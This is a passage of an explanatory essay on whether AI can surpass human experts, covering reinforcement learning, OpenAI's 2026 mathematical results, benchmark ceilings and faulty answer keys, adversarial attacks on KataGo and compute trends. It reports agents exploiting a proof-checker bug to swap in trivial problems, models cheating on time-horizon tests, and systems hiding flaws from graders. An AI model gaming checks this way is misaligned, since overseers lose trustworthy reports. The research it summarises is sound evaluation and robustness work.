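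More controlled experiments also found new abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly combining two of them. The model could then combine more than two. Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They first gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, which got the learning started, and then required a complete solution. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% on some kinds of puzzle.

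Partial credit works because it gives the model something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem. Training on problems that gradually get harder could do the same, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such training takes models beyond their base ability. So Yue and colleagues were probably right about the short training runs they studied, but their finding is not a general limit on learning from results.

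The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less important as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). If training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The model can now prove something it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

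### The case for leaving human data behind

The best-known argument for going further is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, programming and science, because developers have already used most of the good data and human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet.

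Silver and Sutton want systems that learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. The reward would come from measurements in the world, such as a student's exam results, a person's resting heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of a proposed action, because the system can't discover anything better than the expert can recognise. Even someone who can't bake can tell whether a cake tastes good by eating it, while rating the recipe alone is guesswork. Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained to reason like people inherits their mistakes.

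Silver and Sutton are persuasive about the limits of copying, but less so about how much the rest of the world resembles Go. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It could do that because the checks were instant and exact. A system that learns from exam results would get only one reward a year per student, and the exam may measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could correct a badly chosen measurement through their feedback. Users would have to judge whether they like the outcome, which is much easier than judging the method, but they could still be wrong.

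AlphaProof's history is also less radical than their argument. It started from human proofs, as Master started from human games, and both then switched to learning from results.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems directly test whether machines can go beyond their teachers, because there is no solution to copy. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds. In October 2025, a vice president of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing solutions he hadn't known about.

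The evidence improved a lot in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine reported that the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

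Announcements like this don't show how often the models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one without human help or internet access, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

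Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Its successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved.

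These attempts also suggest that the ability is more reliable on some problems than on others. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others only once in three attempts each. It failed every attempt at the other 63 problems, though the requirement for a Lean proof may have hidden some mathematical successes. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

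Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI in a single release.

### What mathematicians found in OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover roughly 9% of them. This only approximates the success rate, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI said the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

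One of the claims was that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to rule out. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

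About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the final error rate, because experts will need a long time to read the rest.

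Even when a proof is written in Lean, people still have to check that it matches the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

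A more serious disagreement concerns OpenAI's 26 October claim that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced. Even when Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement, someone who understands the problem has to check that it is the right statement.

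The models also may not have arrived at every idea independently. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, said it was unclear whether mathematicians who used AI models had unknowingly supplied information that helped the models reach the result first. OpenAI denies using his unpublished work. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods, and that it can take experts a long time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea.

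With those reservations, machines have now proved things that no human teacher knew. Learning from results through reinforcement learning probably contributed a great deal, since OpenAI has used it to train earlier mathematical reasoning models. But nobody outside the company can tell how much, because the model was also trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics and OpenAI has not explained the training in detail.

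### Which tasks have a cheap check

Training on results needs a check that a computer can run millions of times without making many mistakes. Few tasks have one.

| Task | What settles the result | Speed and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Instant and exact |
| Proofs in Lean | A proof checker | Usually fast, and exact for the statement given |
| Mathematics with short answers | An answer key | Instant, but bad reasoning can pass |
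| Programming | Tests | Fast, but tests miss some faults |
| Forecasting | Events | Weeks to years, with a lot of luck in each outcome |
| Laboratory science | Experiments | Days to years, with errors of measurement |
| Essays, advice and strategy | People's judgment | Slow, and experts disagree |

Mathematics belongs in several rows. Some open problems require an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that is hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the vast majority instead require a proof of a general statement. Lean can check many of these proofs, but only if someone can express the statement in Lean, and the proof may depend on standard results that nobody has yet translated.

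Without a formal proof, checking is slow and fallible. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof project. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five were probably right, but experts had found a mistake in one it had been confident about. For the second round, the organisers recruited thirty referees to examine 39 submissions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best model with six or seven problems out of ten. Refereeing on this scale cannot supply the millions of rewards that training needs.

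### Does the skill carry over?

Learning from results could still lead to superhuman performance on tasks that are hard to check, if skills learned on easily checked tasks transfer. There is some reason to expect that they will. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes mathematical problems as a proxy for a wide range of reasoning and planning tasks, and habits such as looking for mistakes and trying another approach are useful in almost any task.

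The direct evidence on whether mathematical skill transfers to other tasks is mixed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models with strong mathematical skills and found that most had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained the same model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved its performance on other tasks too, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. So the training method seems to matter as much as the subject. However, most of the other tasks also had definite right answers, so the study is better evidence of transfer between checkable tasks than of transfer to tasks such as giving advice.

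OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad looks like better evidence, because people had to grade the proofs. An OpenAI researcher said the model had no special training for the olympiad, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who also noted that it used no tools. But the company said it had developed new techniques for tasks that are hard to check. If it trained the model directly on such tasks, the medal shows that those techniques worked but is weak evidence of transfer. The Decoder reported that experts questioned how far the result would generalise to other fields.

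Transfer to writing quality has clearly been incomplete. R1-Zero reasoned well enough to get the right answers, but it mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used human-readable examples to train the version it released as its main model. Some of OpenAI's October manuscripts have a similar problem. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as saying he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A checker that only accepts or rejects proofs doesn't reward a model for explaining them well, and poor explanations make it harder for people to build on the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas if and when they understand them.

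Developers have also tried to create checks for tasks that lack them. They give a judging model a list of criteria, such as that a medical answer should mention a dangerous side effect, and reward answers that meet more of them. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) found that this improved medical answers more than asking the judging model for a single overall score. But people or other models have to write the criteria, and a model judges whether each answer meets them. An answer that is better in a way nobody thought to list gets no extra reward, so the system is again learning from a teacher's idea of good work.

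## How much room there is above expert level, and how to measure it

A machine's score can stop rising because no better performance is possible on the task or because the test can't measure anything better, and a chart of the scores looks the same in both cases. The highest possible score on a task or test is its ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has a low ceiling, since a careful child can learn never to lose. A spelling test of twenty easy words also has a low ceiling, though spelling itself doesn't. A champion and a decent speller would both score twenty on that test, but a harder list would separate them.

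### Perfect play

In a game of pure skill, the ceiling is perfect play. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as AI Impacts (2022) concedes while arguing that superhuman AI is very likely. A machine can therefore only equal them at that game.

Checkers is far more complicated, but the best humans also came close to perfect play. In 1992 Marion Tinsley, the strongest player on record, beat Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. In 2007 Schaeffer's team solved the game by proving that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. A machine with that solution would never have lost to Tinsley, but it would probably have drawn most of their games.

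Nobody has solved chess, and Genewein and colleagues point out that provably perfect play requires searching a tree of possible games too large even for very advanced computers. But the top engines may be close to the ceiling in practice, since they so often draw with each other. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine might draw 98% of its games against a perfect opponent and lose the other 2%. The perfect player's expected score would then be 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 Elo points.

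Organisers of engine tournaments start games from positions that favour one side, with each engine playing both sides in turn, so that more games have a winner and small differences in skill show up in the results. This lets the test distinguish between stronger engines, but it doesn't add any room for improvement in ordinary chess. Some of the steady rise in engine ratings may therefore depend on how testers choose the openings.

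Two similar engines may overlook the same moves, so frequent draws between them don't prove that they play perfectly. In smaller games, researchers can check by comparing programs with exact solvers. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) does this for AlphaZero-style programs in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a chocolate bar and try to avoid a poisoned square. The paper calls a program superhuman if it beats human-level play or strong practical opponents, and perfect only if it picks an optimal move in every legal position. A program can win nearly all its games without being perfect, because its opponents may never reach the positions it would get wrong.

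### Errors that nobody can remove

Outside such games, chance and missing information usually limit performance. No forecaster can expect to call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly. Weather is harder to classify, because it follows physical laws but small errors in the initial measurements grow. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Halving the initial error then keeps a forecast useful for two more days, and gaining ten days means cutting the initial error to 1/32 of its size. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow even faster, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

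The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued from this kind of problem that intelligence has a limit, since extra computing power doesn't help once uncertainty dominates. Kaj Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that such limits exist but that humans aren't necessarily near them. His main evidence is the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters. At the end of its first year, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 and the other participants had 0.37, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

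Before that tournament, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein judged long-range political forecasting impossible, because well-informed experts had done no better at it than newspaper readers. The superforecasters' success at shorter range doesn't refute them, but it shows that the failure of one group of experts is weak evidence of a ceiling. The experts may only have lacked good feedback. Sotala cites a survey by James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. In a field without such feedback, expert level may be low, and a machine that passes it may still be mediocre.

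### Physics, computation and the human brain

The limits of physics leave a lot of room for improvement on the brain. Genewein and colleagues list several of these limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a unit of information. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres per second, and AI Impacts notes that signals in optical cables travel about a million times faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can complete two billion cycles in the same time. These figures are better evidence of how fast a machine could think than of the quality of its thinking.

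Computation also has limits. For some problems, the work needed to find an exact solution roughly doubles with each extra item, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But finding a good approximation often takes much less work, as in chess. Genewein and colleagues say that theory rarely shows in advance how good the approximations can get, so these limits are seldom enough to predict what a machine can do in practice.

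AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. Brains evolved under tight constraints on energy use and head size, while data centres can use far more power and space. This argument, like Chalmers's similar one, is only weak evidence about any particular task. AI Impacts mentions tasks where people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or recording a phone number, and says it hasn't seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks. Where answers can't be improved, a machine could still give them faster or more cheaply.

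### What a better answer is worth

Ed Felten's post on Freedom to Tinker estimates how much people gain when a machine keeps improving after the crossing point. Suppose a right answer is worth R and a wrong one is worth W. If the error rate is e, the average value of a decision is

(1 − e)R + eW = R − e(R − W).

Say a right answer earns a company $10 and a wrong one costs it $90, so R − W is $100. People get 5% of cases wrong, so their decisions are worth $5 each on average. The machine's error rate halves every two years. The company uses people until the machine's error rate falls to 5%, then switches to the machine.

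| Time since the crossing | Error rate | Value per decision | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | $5.00 | 0% |
| 2 years | 2.5% | $7.50 | 50% |
| 4 years | 1.25% | $8.75 | 75% |
| 6 years | 0.625% | $9.38 | 88% |

Perfect answers would be worth $10, so the machine can add at most $5 per decision, and half of that arrives in the first two years. After k halvings, the machine has delivered a share 1 − 2^(−k) of the possible gain, so changing the stakes, R and W, doesn't affect the timing. Over a long period, the graph looks like a single step up. If the irreducible error is 4% of all cases, the step is $1 high.

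Felten says the true gains would probably be somewhat larger, because a better answer to one task may make other tasks easier and people may use more of a service once it improves. He still thinks the model is a long way from supporting an intelligence explosion.

The first of these caveats can change the timing as well as the size of the gain. Suppose a job requires 100 right answers in a row and is worth nothing otherwise. A machine with a 5% error rate succeeds 0.6% of the time. After its error rate halves once, it succeeds 8% of the time, after two halvings 28%, after three 53% and after four 73%. The largest improvement comes with the third halving, years after the machine passed human accuracy on the individual answers. Felten's model therefore fits separate decisions, such as sorting photographs, much better than long projects in which one mistake can ruin the whole result.

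His model also leaves out cost. A machine that makes slightly more mistakes than people can still be worth using if it costs a hundredth as much.

### Wrong answer keys

A test with mistakes in its answer key has a ceiling below 100%, even if the task doesn't. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and a system that works out the right answer never matches a wrong key by luck. With a true error rate e, the system's measured error rate is

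0.05 + 0.95e.

If the true error rate halves every two years, the measured rate falls much more slowly:

| Year | True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 6.2% |

The machine is improving as fast as ever, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that progress was running out, because the score is approaching a false plateau of 5%.

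Wrong keys can also put the crossing point in the wrong place. If people and machines are equally unlikely to match a wrong key, both lose the same proportion of their marks and the crossing stays where it was. But the people who write a test may share misconceptions with the people who take it. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and an expert makes exactly the same mistakes. The expert scores 100% despite a true error rate of 5%. A machine with a true error rate of 1% scores about 94% and appears to be worse than the expert.

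Real tests can have errors in far more than 5% of their problems. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 others.

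The hardest part of the test, Tier 4, had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some of the errors may have been small or in the wording of the question. Still, nobody could have told from a score of 60% whether a model was nearly perfect.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. At least part of that increase had already happened, but the old answer keys had hidden it. A forecaster who put the old and new scores in one series would see a sudden jump that partly reflected the new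 answer keys rather than greater ability.

OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects and graded by automatic tests. In an audit published in February 2026, the company examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so a good programmer whose solutions failed all of those tests could score at most 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A score above 84% could therefore mean that a model remembered what a faulty test required.

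### Measuring skill that no human has

A test that people write and mark works only while they know the right answers. Some other measures don't require anyone to be as good as the machine.

In head-to-head play, the rules determine who won. The main difficulty is that small differences take many games to detect. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which describes a program for a competitive card game, gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a win rate measured over 1,000 games. Near an even score, 3 points are worth about 21 Elo points. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so cutting it to 1 point takes nearly 10,000 games. Programs can play that many games against each other, but no human champion would agree to.

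Real outcomes can also show which forecaster or doctor was right. A machine that spots a tumour missed by a whole panel of radiologists loses a mark if the panel's decision counts as the right answer, but gains one if the result of a later biopsy does. Outcomes take time to arrive, and luck makes small samples unreliable, as it did with the superforecasters' 57 market questions on ForecastBench.

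A proof checker is faster and can confirm mathematics that no human knew, provided the formal statement is correct and the software works. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents struggled, one discovered that a bug in the checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Models have also cheated in time-horizon tests.

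Testers can also hide measurements that already exist and ask the machine to predict them. Since 1994, a regular contest in protein folding has asked entrants to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020. The organisers compared its answers with the laboratory results, so they didn't need to know how well a human could predict the shapes.

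Data compression, which Genewein and colleagues mention as a possible basis for tests, works similarly. A system that gives the next symbol in a file a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/4 takes two bits and one with probability 1/2 takes one. Better predictions make a smaller file, and anyone can compare the sizes. But a system that compresses human writing well has learned to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so the choice of data matters a lot.

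### When people are the only judges

Much of what experts do, such as writing a legal argument or advising a government, can't be scored by its outcome or by a checker. Other experts have to judge the work, so the test can measure quality only up to the point where they stop noticing flaws.

Suppose an expert grading a report notices eight of its ten flaws. A system can learn to get a perfect mark either by fixing those eight, which leaves two flaws, or by hiding them, which leaves all ten. Once a system gets perfect marks, the expert can't tell from them whether it is still improving, has stopped improving, or is only getting better at pleasing the expert.

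Developers need a way to score general ability that gives frequent feedback, works above human level and can expand as quickly as the systems improve. Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty of doing this the evaluation problem. People can't compare superhuman work with their own solutions, and they can't read it fast enough anyway. A powerful system trying hard to raise its score may also find faults in the scoring that nobody anticipated.

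Developers also use such judgments as rewards in training. Silver and Sutton warned that a machine trained this way gets no reward for improvements its judges can't recognise. A limit on what the test can measure can then become a limit on the machine's actual ability.

Judges have some advantages. Finding a flaw is often easier than avoiding it, and another AI can point out flaws for a person to confirm, as happened in the review of FrontierMath. Genewein and colleagues think such help would allow more evaluation, but they say nobody has yet worked out how to make it general and safe. They also suggest automatic contests in which one system sets problems for another, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Contests may measure only the skills they require. Open-ended goals are closer to what people want, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

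### The Go programs that lost to a trick

Even a reliable measure can mislead if it covers only ordinary cases. The Go program KataGo is far better than any professional by every usual measure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Each one played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

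The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got the network to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

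So the researchers trained another attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimated KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

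The attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo beat professionals, but the attacker played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they place every player on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, who learned to beat KataGo by studying these games, also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat almost anyone. Others later used the same trick against several other leading programs.

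KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon hardly ever won, but with further training it learned a variation that worked.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They found attackers that beat all three. *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, gives one of the lower figures.

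| Defending program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
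| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows involve different attackers, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The defences helped by making attacks require more compute, and one new attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring, which people can easily learn to avoid, and the program had not learned the general pattern despite training on many examples.

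The transformer result is less striking because *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that the program was just short of superhuman. The result still suggests that the type of network isn't the cause of the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

### Average skill and worst-case skill

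Game theorists measure worst-case skill by exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply to the opponent's strategy, averaged over the players. It is zero only if no player can gain by switching.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against a copy of itself it averages zero. The best strategy against it is always to play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. Choosing all three equally often has an exploitability of zero, but it also averages zero against every opponent, however weak. If most entrants in a tournament favour rock, always playing paper could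 win it, even though any opponent who noticed would win every game by playing scissors.

Average results can hide large differences in worst-case skill. In the card-game study, two programs that played each other nearly evenly scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the study ran that test only once for each program. Go is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so the attackers' win rates give only a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is.

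The comparison with humans is not entirely fair. Nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such a copy might have weaknesses too. A human who lost to the ring once would also watch for it in the next game, while KataGo's network stays the same until its developers retrain it. But even novices can learn to avoid the ring, so the unfairness can't explain the whole result.

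How much the weakness matters depends on who chooses the cases. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know a trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program wins 98% overall. If half of them do, it wins 51%. Nobody is choosing scans to exploit the weaknesses of a machine that looks for tumours, so its average is a reasonable guide. Fraudsters and hackers do look for weaknesses, and once one of them finds a trick, others can copy it. In 2024, KataGo was far beyond expert level against people who played ordinary Go, but not against someone who had studied how to beat it.

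## What keeps a capability trend going

A task may allow performance well above that of the best humans, but machines will reach it only if whatever has been improving them continues. Time alone does not improve them. A chess engine from 1990, running on its original computer, plays no better today than it did then.

When a capability score rises steadily for many years, the inputs have usually grown exponentially. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a score. If computing power grows tenfold every year, the score rises by 10 points a year. If computing power instead grows by 10 units a year, from 10 to 40, the score rises by 3.0 points in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

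### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, from three yearly factors.

| Input | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | × 1.5 | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | × 2.5 | 38% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | × 3 | 45% |
| All three | × 11.25 | 100% |

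Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the product (ln 3 / ln 11.25 is about 0.45, for example). Genewein and colleagues round the product down to 10 to be cautious, and warn that the true figure could be much larger or smaller. The hardware factor is based on six decades of data, and the other two are based on about one decade.

An algorithmic factor of 3 means a result that took 900 chips one year takes 300 the next. Most of this gain comes from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A newer estimate of the factor is 6, which would double the product to 22.5.

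### If spending stopped growing

Suppose companies went on buying hardware but spent the same amount every year. The spending factor would drop to 1, and effective compute would grow by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year. If skill rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the new rate of progress as a share of the old one is

ln 4.5 / ln 11.25 = 1.50 / 2.42 ≈ 0.62.

Progress would slow to about 62% of its former rate, so a machine five years from a human baseline would instead be eight years away. If hardware also stopped getting cheaper, the rate would fall to 45% and the wait would grow to eleven years.

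The extrapolation depends on the assumption that capability grows with the logarithm of compute. Chess supports this assumption, since each doubling of hardware has added a roughly similar number of rating points. For language models, Genewein and colleagues say that simple scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges but sometimes fail. They think exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

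In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested a version of the link using the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family's developer had trained its models with much the same algorithms.

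The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A fit with one slope for both model families, and a separate starting level for each combination of family and test, accounted for 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because the Llama models had all learned from the same amount of text, whatever their size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. They don't consider the evidence decisive, since it covers only two families.

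In this version, the logarithm of the time horizon rises steadily, so the 62% applies to the number of doublings per year. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With flat spending, they would still grow exponentially, but would double about every eleven months.

### When better algorithms need more compute

The 62% may be too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year after spending levelled off. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of ideas:

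rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing power available for experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms can improve at a constant percentage rate only if A^β grows at the same rate as E^λ. In the long run, algorithmic progress and everything that depends on it are therefore proportional to the growth of experimental compute.

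With flat spending, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3.75 (1.5 × 2.5). On this model, progress would fall to about 31% of its former rate (ln 1.5 / ln 3.75), half the earlier figure. Time horizons would double about every 23 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget, in which growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In the resulting projection, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

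Whitfill and colleagues describe these dates as an illustration, and the dates depend on one company's budget plans from 2025. The model also assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by experiments, not by ideas from people or AI systems. This rules out AI systems doing research that speeds up progress without more hardware.

### Money and power

Spending is the input whose growth most obviously has to slow. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and multiplies that amount by 2.5 every year would be spending almost $1 trillion a year after five years and $95 trillion a year after ten, which is most of what the world now produces in a year.

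Investors are still interested. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history. That would pay for two years of growth, but not three, at the imaginary company above.

Electricity could become a limit too. If chips also do 1.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year, power use grows as fast as spending. The successor to a data centre that draws 100 megawatts today would draw nearly 10 gigawatts in five years, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Genewein and colleagues add that moving data between thousands of chips can take up a growing share of the time, so extra chips contribute less.

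Their best reply is that revenue from AI can fund its growth. More capable systems do more valuable work, which brings in money for more hardware, while AI research makes AI use hardware and energy more efficiently. They think the trends could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade.

That seems possible for a few years. But each year's progress costs 2.5 times as much as the previous year's, so revenue eventually has to grow about as fast. Systems that are only slightly better than cheaper ones may not earn enough, especially on tasks where a good answer is already close to the best possible one.

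### Human-written text

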